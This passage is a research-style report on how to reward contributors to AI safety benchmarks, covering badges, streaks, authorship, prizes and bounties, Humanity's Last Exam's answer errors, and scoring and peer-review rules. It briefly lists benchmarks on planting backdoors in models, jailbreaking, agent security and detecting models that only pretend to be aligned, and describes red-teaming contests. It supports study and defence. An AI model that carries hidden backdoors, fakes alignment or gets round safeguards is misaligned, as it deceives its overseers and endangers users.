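Some of that pattern would appear even if nobody wanted badges. An editor who works in random bursts and ignores badges is more likely to pass 80 edits during a burst than during a quiet week, so his activity will seem to peak around the badge and fall afterwards. Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020), in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, fitted a model of individual behaviour to data from thousands of Stack Overflow users and found that badges influence fewer people than researchers had thought. A small group produced much of the change in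 average activity, and most of that group nearly stopped the activity once they had the badge.

Status levels have a similar weakness. *Do Incentive Hierarchies Induce User Effort?* (Goes, Guo and Lin, 2016) followed members of an online knowledge exchange as they rose through its ranks. Contributions increased in the short term but declined after people reached a rank. A 2023 study of the *effects of rewards on incentivizing the creation of User Generated Content* found the same pattern with milestone badges on a board-game site. Likes from other users were associated with longer and richer posts there, while monetary tips were associated with more frequent but shorter ones. Neither study assigned rewards at random, so the artefact that affects badges could also exaggerate the rise and fall around ranks.

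The spacing of privilege levels may make the decline worse for experienced contributors. Stack Overflow has 12 levels at or below 200 points and only 13 between 250 and 25,000, so a regular contributor can go months without reaching a new one.

A streak counter has no final level. GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code, used to show on each developer's profile how many days in a row they had contributed. It removed the counters without warning in May 2016. In *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020) compared the behaviour of 433,138 developers before and after the removal.

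Long streaks became much rarer. Of the streaks of at least 14 days that began in early 2016, 4.4 percent lasted more than 100 days, compared with 2.0 percent of those that began a year later. Among developers with streaks of 20 days or more, the share of contributions made on weekends fell slightly, from 24.3 to 24.0 percent. In streaks of at least 60 days, the share of days with just one contribution fell from 36 to 32 percent.

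Some developers had apparently been making a single contribution a day, the minimum needed to keep their streaks going. Moldon and colleagues suspect that these contributions were of little use, but they did not measure the quality of the code. In a safety benchmark, someone protecting a streak could submit a trivial rewording every day, and a maintainer would have to review each one.

The researchers also looked at developers who joined public challenges to code for 100 days in a row. Many stopped almost exactly at 100 days and never reached 105. A streak can therefore have a final level if people set one for themselves.

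### When the response is a rejection

The first person newcomers hear from is often someone undoing their work. Gallus cites research showing that new Wikipedia editors are more likely to receive a warning than a welcome, and that having their changes reverted makes them much less willing to continue. On the German Wikipedia, newcomers may also wait a long time for an established editor to approve their changes before the public can see them. Someone who sends a first pull request to a benchmark is in much the same position.

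It is hard to say how much of the loss is due to rejection, because people whose edits get reverted probably write worse edits on average, and some would have left anyway. The effect may depend on skill. Among the T-shirt designers Riedl and colleagues studied, harsh ratings were associated with weaker designers leaving and stronger ones returning. Criticism can also increase activity. Jiang mentions a study by Deolankar and colleagues in which negative feedback on Reddit led people to comment more, but they may have been arguing back, which would not help a benchmark.

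A safety benchmark has to reject faulty items, even if that hurts contributors' feelings, because an item with a wrong scoring standard could make a dangerous system look safe. When reviewers reject an item, they can say which part fails and what would fix it, and they can tell a newcomer whose item merely duplicates another that the idea was sound. None of these experiments compared helpful rejections with blunt ones, so this advice rests on common sense and on the evidence that people value a real response.

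### Early recognition that compounds

Early recognition can lead to more recognition. In the 2012 barnstar experiment, 12 of the 100 recipients later received at least one more barnstar from other editors, compared with 2 of the 100 editors who had not been given one. Those 12 had not worked harder than the other recipients beforehand. Restivo and van de Rijt conclude that the first award raised their standing, so other people noticed them more.

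Experiments on other sites have also found that early recognition can lead to more. Wachs and colleagues describe one by Muchnik and colleagues, in which a single positive vote on a social news site raised a comment's final rating by 25 percent because later voters followed the earlier one. In another, van de Rijt and colleagues gave small early successes to random people on crowdfunding, rating and petition sites. These led to further success, though larger gifts brought diminishing returns. But in their own data, Wachs and colleagues found that an experimental upvote did not attract further upvotes. Whether recognition compounds seems to depend on the site, and perhaps on whether others can see who has already received it.

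When two people do equally good work on a benchmark, one may come to be seen as the expert because a maintainer happened to praise her first. She may then be invited to review and speak, while the other gradually stops contributing. Barnstars could widen this gap if, as in the follow-up, they encourage the most active people and discourage the rest.

Spreading recognition more widely may also increase contributions. In Jiang's simulation of Stack Overflow, tripling the votes on answers that already had at least one raised the number of contributors by 15 percent, while giving every high-quality answer one extra vote raised it by 25 percent. These are model estimates, and the two policies add different numbers of votes, but the results fit the experimental finding that an extra vote has less effect on people who already have a lot of reputation. A maintainer could keep a list of good contributions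 that nobody has thanked yet and thank those first.

### What makes recognition last

Public recognition appears to have the longest-lasting effect. The Edelweiss award was public and its effect continued for four quarters, while anonymous votes had most of their effect within a month. The comparison isn't proof, because it involves different sites and different kinds of people. Recognition also doesn't have to be public to work, since the anonymous votes had some effect. Only about 6 percent of Edelweiss winners chose to display the award more prominently, but image motivation may still play a part, because a person can enjoy being known as helpful without advertising it. Publicly thanking everyone who has done solid work also avoids the weakness of naming only the top givers.

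Recognition should be hard to get without doing the work. Gallus points out that an award loses its value if too many people have it. The screening for the Edelweiss excluded anyone without at least one surviving contribution to an article, which is a low bar but still requires some work. A streak counter is much easier to satisfy with filler. An automatic "thank you for contributing!" after every pull request gives people no information about their work. The experimental votes looked as if another user had read the post and found it useful, and a message everyone knows is automatic would probably have less effect.

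Recognition also has to come from a community the contributor values. Many contributors to AI safety benchmarks are researchers, and their most important audience may be a hiring committee. In the survey *Gaps between Open Science activities and actual recognition systems*, 54.5 percent of researchers wanted their open-science work to count in evaluations and career progress, while 14.3 percent wanted special awards or bonuses. A postdoc may therefore value authorship of a benchmark's paper more than a badge on its website. An independent volunteer might value a public thank-you from a respected safety researcher more than either.

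Speed probably helps, but the evidence for it is the weakest. The upvotes arrived within hours on questions and after three days on answers, while the Edelweiss came an average of about two weeks after the newcomer's last edit and had the longest effect. None of the three experiments varied the delay. Speed matters in practice because people who have left the site never see the message. Gallus considered only newcomers whose first and last edits were at least five days apart, partly because they were more likely to come back and find the award. Someone who has fixed one scoring bug in a benchmark may never look at the repository again, so a maintainer who wants to thank them should email them that week.

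## What have AI benchmarks offered contributors, and what did they get?

AI benchmark projects have mostly offered contributors authorship of a paper, prizes or bounties. A prize goes only to the best entries in a contest, whereas a bounty goes to any work that meets stated criteria. These offers have attracted plenty of contributions, but of uneven quality. Humanity's Last Exam, the best-documented case, offered money and authorship for questions that AI systems couldn't answer, and audits later found many wrong answers in it. None of the programmes below compared people who could earn a reward with similar people who couldn't, so their records don't show how much would have been contributed without the rewards.

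### Authorship

BIG-bench, a well-known early example, is a large collection of tests for language models from the early 2020s. Anyone could submit tasks through a public code repository, and people whose tasks the organisers accepted could become co-authors of the paper. Offering co-authorship costs an organiser almost nothing and suits academics, who need publications.

Every Eval Ever makes a similar offer to people who contribute results. It is a public database that stores benchmark scores in one standard format, so that researchers can compare results from papers, websites and log files. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe such infrastructure as a public good in *Every Eval Ever*. The project lists its contributors publicly, and those who make a "substantive" contribution to a release become co-authors of its paper. The contributor guide explains file names and formats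 in detail but doesn't specify how much work counts as substantive.

By 4 May 2026, the project had received over a hundred data contributions, with more than 200,000 results from 2,273 benchmarks, mostly tests of capability. The paper has 48 authors, but authorship may not be the main reason people contributed, because contributing is fairly easy. Many contributors only have to submit scores that someone has already published, or logs from tests they have already run. Batzner and colleagues also provide software that converts the logs of three popular evaluation tools, because they regard reformatting by hand as a large barrier.

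An automatic check confirms that each file has the right fields but doesn't verify that the score is correct. About 98 percent of the rows don't identify the platform that ran the model. This isn't necessarily the contributors' fault, because the database is designed to accept incomplete records and many original sources never gave these details. But how a test is run can greatly affect the score. LLaMA 65B, an older model, scored 63.7 on a general knowledge test with one piece of evaluation software and 48.8 with another.

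Stanford's Predictive AI Evaluation Competition, which took entries from September to the end of November 2026, offered contributors authorship. Teams wrote programs to predict whether an AI system would answer a benchmark question correctly, so the contest was about measurement methods rather than safety itself. According to Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, every team that submits an entry shares in the authorship of a paper on the results, while the top teams get a separate named tier and present their methods at a workshop. The organisers only began their final review on 1 December, so it is too early to judge what the offer produced.

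The lower tier means that nobody misses out on authorship by one place, but teams can qualify with very little work. The organisers judge entries by their Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A program that always predicts 0.5 is off by 0.5 every time, so it scores 0.25. The organisers' instructions give this program as an example of a complete, valid submission, and the authorship rule mentions no minimum score, so a team could apparently earn authorship with two lines of code. A safety benchmark that offered authorship for every submitted item, good or bad, would have the same problem.

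### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a capability benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, built by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a $500,000 prize pool for contributors, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

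Contributors first had to show that leading AI models couldn't answer their questions. They made more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed to answer about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers. At most 550 of the 2,500 questions in the final set won a prize, so more than three quarters of them earned their writers no more than authorship.

Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is one contributor's account. He won no money but became one of just over 1,000 co-authors of the benchmark's paper. The models were harder to beat than he expected because the organisers used the latest versions, and he was used to the free ones. He thought the prize pool "incredibly generous" until Scale AI, one of the organisers, sold a 49 percent stake to Meta for $14.8 billion a few months later. The FrontierMath dispute also suggests that contributors may judge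 a reward partly by what the organiser gains.

### How a difficulty rule can reward a faulty question

A rule that questions must defeat current models favours hard questions, but it also favours questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The contributor sees that every model failed and may honestly believe the question is excellent.

This effect could be large. Of the exam's 70,000 attempts, only 13,000, or about 19 percent, got past the models. If 3 percent of the attempts, or 2,100, had a wrong official answer and all of those got past the models, they would make up about 16 percent of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. The rule would then have raised the share of faulty questions more than fivefold without anyone cheating.

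The 3 percent is made up, and the real effect was probably smaller. Some models make the same mistake as the person who wrote the question, so they give the official answer and the question fails the test. Many of the 70,000 attempts may also have been repeated tries at the same question. But the share of faulty questions grows as models can answer more questions, because it is mostly sound questions that drop out.

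Human reviewers were supposed to catch such mistakes, but they did not have to verify an answer fully if this would take more than five minutes, even for questions that few people in the world can answer.

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, later checked the biology and chemistry questions using human experts and AI. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29 percent had answers that were incorrect or misleading according to published research. Phan and colleagues give lower figures from later audits, in which experts disagreed with about 15.4 percent of the answers overall and about 18 percent in biology, chemistry and health. The figures measure slightly different things, since an expert who disagrees with an answer can be mistaken, and a misleading answer isn't always false. Even the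 lowest figure is high for a test on which leading models' scores differ by only a few points.

The audits led to several corrected versions. FutureHouse released a smaller set of biology and chemistry questions that it had checked, and the exam's organisers started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep revising. In the largest repair, *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions.

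| Result of the check | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept without changes | 668 | 27 percent |
| Revised and checked again | 1,143 | 46 percent |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28 percent |

Some of the questions in that 73 percent may not have been wrong, because some revisions may have changed only the worked explanation, and many uncertain questions come from fields where the team couldn't settle the answer. Correcting questions took far more work than a five-minute review. For each question that looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and other experts chose between them or combined them.

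Zhai and colleagues then tested eight leading models on the original and corrected versions. Accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on items whose original question or answer had been wrong. One would expect this if correct answers to the faulty items had been marked wrong.

The gain may be somewhat inflated, however. The team used AI models to look for errors and suggest repairs, so the corrected answers may favour what models usually say, although human experts made the final decisions. The researchers also work for Alibaba, which makes its own language models. Still, such a bias would have to be very strong to explain a 30-point gain by itself.

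A safety benchmark could have the same problem if it paid for prompts that make leading chatbots give unsafe replies. Suppose a contributor writes a question about a medicine and gets the safe dose wrong in the scoring standard. Every chatbot that gave the correct dose would be marked as unsafe, and the prompt would look like an important discovery.

### Prizes for safety work

SafeBench is the largest prize programme specifically for safety benchmarks among these cases. The Center for AI Safety opened it in March 2024 with $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and took submissions for eleven months. It offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000 for benchmarks on topics such as resistance to attack, monitoring and alignment. All code and data had to be public unless the organisers made an exception for dangerous material.

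The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* reported nearly one hundred submissions and announced the winners. A panel judged each benchmark on how clearly it assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate.

| Winner | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Skill at 40 professional-level cybersecurity tasks |
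| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether AI agents stay secure when they handle untrusted data |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Whether attackers can plant hidden behaviour in a model |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Ability to exploit known flaws in web applications |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether models that also read images resist attempts to bypass their safeguards |
| Poser | $20,000 | Whether examining a model's internals can reveal that it only pretends to be aligned |
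| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | What a model knows about itself and its situation |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Ability to find and fix mistakes in biology lab protocols |

The competition clearly identified useful work. By the time Cybench won, the American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic had already used it to test leading models. It is much less clear that the prizes led to this work. Benchmarks published after the competition opened were eligible, so a team could have spent a year on a paper, published it a week after the launch and entered it with little extra effort.

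Prizes can also attract many entries without producing much new information. In 2022, OpenAI asked the public for examples of problematic replies from ChatGPT and offered 20 prizes of $500 in credits for using its models. It received 1,500 entries, for about $7 of prize value each. But one researcher told Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studied such schemes in 2023, that OpenAI's researchers learned nothing valuable from the entries, though they did get more examples of known problems. The researcher mainly blamed the contest's design and would in future ask each entrant for several examples of one specific fault. This is one person's opinion, and outsiders can't check it because OpenAI didn't publish the entries.

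Gray Swan, an AI security company, pays people to find failures in AI systems through a website called the Arena. These failures can suggest new benchmark items, though finding them is not the same as writing a benchmark. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company reopened the site in October 2026 with its largest competition so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes. The new site also has permanent challenges for beginners and training certificates, and top performers can earn invitations to help test real systems.

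In an earlier Arena contest, run with the UK's AI Security Institute, Gray Swan split the prize money between awards for overall rank, the number of failures found, finding a particular failure first, and pointing out where systems refused harmless requests. Newcomers also won prizes for finding their first failure, and the top ten contestants got fast-tracked job interviews with Gray Swan and the institute.

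The top five contestants each found 924 failures, so speed decided their ranks.

| Rank | Prize for rank | Total prizes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $7,332 |
| 2 | $1,750 | $5,914 |
| 3 | $1,500 | $6,740 |
| 4 | $1,250 | $9,262 |
| 5 | $1,000 | $3,659 |

Prizes for rank made up less than a quarter of what these five people won, and the person in fourth place earned the most. The gap between first and second place was only $250, which probably made small differences in speed less worth competing over. Spreading the money over several goals also gave people who had no chance of coming first a reason to take part.

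Money doesn't seem to have been enough to keep people interested, though. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the community had grown to about 15,000 people, counted by participation in its chat channel, but would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked hard to keep them engaged. The best performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne, but tests of AI agents require more technical skill than tests of chatbots did, so fewer people are able and willing to do the work.

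In *AI safety prizes*, OscarD (2026) argues for more use of prizes in the field. A reader named Austin replied that supporters of prizes tend to underrate everything except the money. He thinks organisers also need to approach possible entrants directly, make it easy to take part and give quick feedback. He offers examples from writing contests but no data, though his view fits Gray Swan's experience.

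### Bounties for individual tests

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, opened a bounty programme in late 2024 for tests of dangerous capabilities in autonomous AI systems. Applicants submitted a design. If the institute approved it, they received £2,000 for computing costs and built the test with feedback from staff. The institute expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for each successful test, and more for exceptional ones.

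METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, instead offered $300 for each hour that a professional would need to complete the task. In an earlier call, *Bounty*, METR asked for tasks that take a person more than two hours, and ideally some that take more than twenty. At $300 an hour, a two-hour task would earn $600 and a twenty-hour task would earn $6,000.

These formulas create slightly different incentives. A developer who spends 60 hours building a task that a professional could finish in 5 hours would get at least £6,000 at the UK's hourly rates, but only $1,500 from METR. The UK formula is fairer to someone whose task is short but hard to build. It also gives people a reason to exaggerate their hours, although the institute reduced this risk by adjusting the payment for the quality of the result. METR's formula encourages people to look for tasks that are easy to build but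 take a long time to complete, such as repetitive ones.

It is hard to say how well either programme worked. The UK institute extended its deadline because more people were interested than it had expected, but a design submitted in an application still has to be turned into a working test. METR has paused new submissions indefinitely. The pause alone doesn't show that bounties failed, since METR may have had enough tasks or found them too much work to check.

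### Comparing the programmes

| Programme | What it tests | Offer and rule | What arrived | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | Mostly capability | Co-authorship for substantive contributions | Over 100 data contributions by May 2026 | Files pass a format check, but many details are missing |
| Stanford competition | Measurement methods | Authorship for every team, with a higher tier for the top | Too early to say | Too early to say |
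| Humanity's Last Exam | Capability | $500,000 for the best 550 questions and co-authorship for accepted ones, which had to defeat models | 13,000 questions for review, 2,500 in the final set | Experts disagreed with about 15 percent of answers |
| OpenAI feedback contest | Safety | 20 prizes of $500 in credits | 1,500 entries | Little new insight, according to one researcher |
| SafeBench | Safety | $250,000 for the eight best benchmarks | Nearly 100 submissions | At least one winner in use by governments and a developer |
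| Gray Swan Arena, 2026 | Safety | $300,000 in prizes for finding failures | Unclear | Unclear |
| UK bounty | Safety | £2,000 for computing, then about £3,000 to £15,000 per successful task | More interest than expected | Unclear |
| METR bounty | Safety | $300 per hour a professional would need | Unclear, now paused | Unclear |

The safety programmes have published less about their results than Humanity's Last Exam has, so organisers of safety benchmarks have to learn mostly from a capability benchmark. A faulty question in a capability benchmark distorts a ranking but is unlikely to make anyone trust a dangerous system.

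The amount paid per entry is a poor guide to which offer worked best. OpenAI's contest paid about $7 per entry, Humanity's Last Exam paid $200 per question in its final set, and SafeBench paid around $2,500 per submission. According to Rethink Priorities, ordinary bug bounties, which reward people for finding security flaws in software, attract roughly one participant for every $50 of prize money. At that rate, SafeBench would have attracted 5,000 people. It got far fewer entries because building a benchmark can take months, while reporting a bad chatbot reply takes minutes.

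The table also can't show what any of these rewards caused, because there is no comparison group. *EternalMath (2026)*, a paper on generating mathematics questions automatically, states that Humanity's Last Exam "required" a prize pool of $500,000 to attract so many experts. But the exam also offered authorship, well-known organisers and the entertaining challenge of beating an AI. Nobody ran the same exam without the money, so the prizes may have brought in most of the questions or hardly any. The paper also promotes a cheaper alternative to expert questions, which is a reason to stress their cost.

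Every Eval Ever received its contributions without paying for them, but this doesn't show that money is unnecessary, because sending in existing scores takes much less work than writing a question the best models can't answer.

### Who bears the risk?

A prize and a bounty can cost an organiser the same amount but be very different offers to an entrant. Suppose an organiser has $20,000 for new safety tests, and ten equally able people are each willing to write one. Each test takes 40 hours to write, and they value their time at $40 an hour, so each writer puts in $1,600 worth of time.

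The organiser could give the whole $20,000 to the writer of the best test, or she could pay a $2,500 bounty for each test that meets a published standard. Each test has an 80 percent chance of meeting that standard.

| | Prize | Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting paid | 10 percent | 80 percent |
| Payment if successful | $20,000 | $2,500 |
| Average payment per entrant | $2,000 | $2,000 |
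| Gain if successful, after the cost of time | $18,400 | $900 |
| Loss if unsuccessful | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Organiser's average cost | $20,000 | $20,000 |

An entrant gains $400 on average under either the prize or the bounty. But nine of the ten entrants lose $1,600 under the prize, compared with about two under the bounty. A graduate student with rent to pay may be less willing to take that risk than someone with savings or a salary.

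If twenty people compete for the prize, each has a 5 percent chance of winning and an average payment of $1,000, which is less than their time is worth. People deciding whether to enter usually don't know how many others will. Under the bounty, extra entrants don't reduce anyone's chance of being paid, but having twenty raises the organiser's average bill to $40,000. The bounty therefore moves much of the risk from the entrants to the organiser, who may need to limit the number of tests she will buy.

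The UK programme reduced the entrants' risk further by asking for a design first. If the two unsuccessful people in the example had learned after four hours that their designs were unsuitable, they would have lost $160 each instead of $1,600. The £2,000 for computing also helped, because applicants received it before they knew whether their test would earn the full bounty.

Entering SafeBench was much riskier for teams that started from nothing, because they might have spent months on a benchmark and only about one submission in twelve won. Teams that already had a finished paper could enter with very little effort. Such a prize appeals most to people who have already done the work, which is another reason to doubt that SafeBench caused much of the work it rewarded.

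Prizes are still better in some cases. OscarD argues that they suit problems where nobody can predict who will succeed but a good solution is easy to recognise. A bounty requires the organiser to write down in advance what she will accept. This is fairly easy for a test of a known failure, but much harder for a danger that nobody has thought of yet.

### Do prizes discourage sharing?

People competing for a prize have a reason to withhold useful work from one another, such as the early results, failed approaches and software tools that OscarD mentions. If five teams are building benchmarks for the same contest, each may write its own version of the same scoring code and spend a month on an approach that another team has already found useless.

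The Stanford competition did not allow teams to share code or predictions before it closed, which protected the contest from copying. The top ten teams had to release their code to appear in the final ranking, but this came too late to save the other teams any work, and the requirement didn't apply to lower-ranked teams.

How much is lost when contributors don't share unfinished work depends on what they are making. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam wrote separate questions, so they had fairly little to gain from seeing one another's drafts. Whole benchmarks have more parts that others could reuse. SafeBench avoided some of the problem by accepting papers that were already public, so teams could share their work before the deadline and still enter.

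OscarD responds to the objection by suggesting smaller prizes along the way for partial results and promising failures, on condition that people share what they found. For example, a contest could offer $2,000 after three months for the most useful scoring code and require the winner to publish it. The organiser would have to judge unfinished work more often, and a team with a very good idea might still hold it back for the main prize. But teams gain less from keeping routine tools and failed approaches secret, and sharing those alone would prevent a good deal of duplicated work.

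OscarD also suggests combining prizes with money up front, which would help people who can't afford to work for months without pay. The UK institute partly did this with its computing awards. It also offered to introduce applicants with similar ideas to each other, so they could build one test together instead of competing.

Safety benchmarks can't always require publication, because some test items would be dangerous or useless once public. SafeBench decided case by case whether to release data on dangerous capabilities. For such material, an organiser could pay people to share partial results with a small group of approved contributors, but this would make it harder for newcomers to join.

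## How can rewards favour good contributions over many contributions?

A reward for each accepted item lets contributors earn more by writing either better items or more of them. Organisers can make quantity less attractive by deducting points from an author's score for each item submitted, withholding the reward until an item proves useful, or limiting how much each person may submit. Most of these methods need someone to judge quality, which has become the hard part because AI can now write a plausible item in seconds and an expert may need hours to check it.

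### A score that adds up quality

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose PeerBench, a platform where contributors write hidden items, reviewers rate them and developers submit AI systems for testing. Its contributor leaderboard uses this rule:

contributor score = sum of the quality of the contributor's items + bonuses

At least three reviewers rate each item −1, 0, 1 or 2. The item's quality is the average of their ratings, weighted towards reviewers with better records. The bonuses reward proof of expertise, such as a university email address or a GitHub profile.

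An item that reviewers rate below zero lowers its author's score, but any item rated above zero raises it, however little it adds. A contributor who writes 40 items rated 0.3 therefore scores 12 and ranks above one who writes 10 items rated 0.9 and scores 9, even though the 40 items are barely useful and reviewers had to read four times as many. Subtracting 0.5 from each rating reverses the order, because only items rated above 0.5 then raise the score.

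| Scoring rule | 40 items of quality 0.3 | 10 items of quality 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of quality | 12 | 9 |
| Sum of (quality − 0.5) | −8 | 4 |
| The same, but items below the bar count as 0 | 0 | 4 |

Any bar above 0.1 would put the second contributor ahead here. A sensible bar roughly equals the burden on the project of reviewing and keeping one more item, measured on the same scale as quality. Ranking people by the average quality of their items would also remove the reward for quantity, but then someone with a single excellent item could stay at the top without writing another.

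The bar is hard on newcomers. Someone whose first two items score 0.3 and 0.4 ends up at −0.3, below people who have contributed nothing, and could improve their score by opening a new account. Counting items below the bar as 0 solves this but removes the penalty for submitting junk. If the 40 items were 8 of quality 0.8 and 32 of quality 0.175, they would still average 0.3, but their author would score 2.4 instead of −8. One compromise is to count items below the bar as 0 only if they are among a person's first five.

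The bar also discourages risky items. Suppose an item about an unfamiliar danger has a one in four chance of reaching a quality of 1.6 and is worth nothing otherwise. After subtracting the bar, it scores −0.1 on average, while a routine item of quality 0.6 scores 0.1. If weak items count as 0, the risky item averages 0.275 and becomes the better choice. Counting weak items as 0 therefore encourages people to take chances, but it also removes the penalty for junk. An organiser who wants both caution and ambition may need a separate prize for exceptional items. PeerBench's scale makes the problem worse because it stops at 2, so an item that reveals an unknown danger earns less than seven items of quality 0.3.

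Reputation creates another problem. PeerBench uses it to decide how much each item counts towards the scores of AI systems:

weight = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × (reputation / 100, up to a maximum of 2)

The weight can't fall below zero. A useless item of quality 0 from a contributor with a reputation of 200 gets a weight of 0.6, more than the 0.56 for an item of quality 0.8 from someone with no reputation. Since reputation follows the contributor score, people can build it up by submitting many mediocre items. Wohnig and colleagues offer the formula only as an example, and an organiser could leave reputation out once an item has enough reviews.

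### Why agreement is a poor test of reviewers

All of these scores depend on the reviewers' ratings. PeerBench ranks reviewers by how well their ratings correlate with the items' final quality. Reviewers with consistently low scores can lose their place, and participants can lose a deposit for "systematic deviation from consensus".

This is a reasonable way to catch people who rate at random, but it penalises a reviewer for being right when everyone else is wrong. Suppose the consensus on five items is 2, 1, 1, 0 and 2. A reviewer who gives the same ratings has a correlation of 1. If she alone notices that the last item lists a dangerous dose of a medicine as safe, and rates it −1, her correlation falls to about 0.1. PeerBench also lets reviewers see the ratings an item already has, so copying is easy. Hiding the ratings until everyone has finished would help, although reviewers could still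 guess what the others will think.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) describes peer prediction, a method designed to reward honest judgement even when nobody knows the right answer. The organiser turns one reviewer's report into a forecast of what a second reviewer will report, and pays the first reviewer according to the forecast's accuracy.

Suppose 10 percent of items are faulty, and reviewers suspect a fault in 80 percent of the faulty items and 10 percent of the sound ones. A reviewer who suspects a fault can work out that a second reviewer has only a 43 percent chance of suspecting one too. If the organiser pays for agreement, the first reviewer does best by reporting that the item is sound. Under peer prediction, the organiser instead treats her report as a forecast of the chance that the second reviewer will report a fault, which is 43 percent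 if she reports "faulty" and 12 percent if she reports "sound". Her penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, as in the Brier score.

| What the reviewer sees | Average penalty if she reports it | Average penalty if she reports the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| A fault | 0.245 | 0.343 |
| No fault | 0.103 | 0.201 |

Honesty now has the lower penalty in both rows. But the result assumes that the second reviewer is honest, that the two work independently, and that the organiser and reviewers agree on all the percentages. Reviewers can also gain by colluding. If they all call every item sound without reading it, each reviewer's penalty is only 0.014, compared with an average of 0.127 when everyone is honest.

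In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams had people play a peer prediction game online. The players learned to coordinate on reports that carried no information. Most players were honest when the experimenters paid a flat rate instead.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know the percentages. Each reviewer gives a judgement and also predicts how the other reviewers will answer. A judgement earns more if it is more common than people predicted:

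score for a judgement = log(actual share / predicted share)

A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. If 30 percent of reviewers call an item faulty when the group had predicted 15 percent, that judgement scores 0.69. "Sound" scores −0.19, because 70 percent chose it and the group had predicted 85 percent. A minority can therefore earn more than the majority. The method assumes that reviewers who notice a real fault will predict more "faulty" judgements than other reviewers will.

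The original method assumes a large group of people who start from the same beliefs, but a benchmark item may have only three reviewers. In 2012, Witkowski and Parkes developed a version for yes-or-no questions that works with as few as three people. However, reviewers in a small field may know one another and could still agree on their answers in advance.

For most benchmarks, a simpler check is probably better. An organiser can mix in some items with known faults and see which reviewers find them. This only tests for kinds of fault already found, but it doesn't punish disagreement, and it works with flat pay.

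### Credit for items that prove useful

An organiser can also wait to see what a contribution achieves before rewarding it. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a Participation Ledger that links each contribution to the changes and tests that came from it. For example, if a resident complains that an image generator leaves wheelchair paths out of its street designs, the developers turn the complaint into a test and run it on every new version. If the fault returns and the test catches it, the resident earns credit, which an organisation can convert into money. Credit can go to a pseudonym or a group.

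Under this rule, 40 items that never catch anything earn nothing. The rule also rewards the continuing value of people's work, unlike a single payment on acceptance. But contributors may have to wait years, and their credit depends partly on luck. If a developer fixes a fault permanently because of someone's test, the test never fails again and its author earns nothing more, even though the test worked.

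A test can also fail because the test itself is wrong. Paying for every failure would reward faulty scoring standards, much as the difficulty rule did in Humanity's Last Exam, so someone has to confirm each fault before the contributor gets credit. Mushkani expects people to submit poor contributions to collect credits and suggests caps, quality checks and random audits. He based the design on documents from four urban AI projects and checked that software could store the records, but he hasn't tested whether the credits change what people contribute. Benchmark organisers could try paying a modest sum when they accept a test and adding credit later for confirmed faults it catches.

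Another measure is available as soon as several systems have taken the test. Item discrimination is how well an item separates strong systems from weak ones. A simple version subtracts the share of low-scoring systems that pass the item from the share of high-scoring systems that pass it. With ten systems, ranked by their results on the other items, it might look like this:

| Top five that pass | Bottom five that pass | Discrimination | Possible explanation |
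|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.8 | The item separates safer systems from less safe ones |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | It is too easy, or it guards against an old fault |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | It is broken, or all ten systems share a danger |
| 1 | 4 | −0.6 | The scoring standard is wrong, or the item tests a different kind of safety |

Discrimination helps find items that need review, and a negative value is a strong reason to check the answer. It is less suitable for setting rewards on a safety benchmark, because an item that every system fails has zero discrimination but may be the most important one in the set.

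Contributors can also choose items that separate systems for the wrong reason. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of two equally able systems that each solve half of all possible questions. A test of only the questions that the first solves and the second fails would make the first look far better. An organiser can reduce this risk by measuring how well an item separates systems that came out after the contributor submitted it.

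### When AI writes the submissions

The time each submission took used to limit how much people could gain from rewards for quantity. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) shows that AI can break the link between effort and apparent quality. On an online job platform, applicants who spent longer on a proposal used to write stronger ones. Among applicants who used the platform's AI writing tool, those who spent longer tended to submit weaker proposals, although AI-written proposals were stronger on average than earlier ones.

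AI can make contributions better or worse. In the model of academic publishing in *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), easier polishing draws authors' time away from substance, while easier execution makes substantive work more attractive, and either effect can be larger. A doctor who lets AI write the scoring code may have more time to decide which dangerous answers to test for, but someone who lets AI write everything may contribute only polish.

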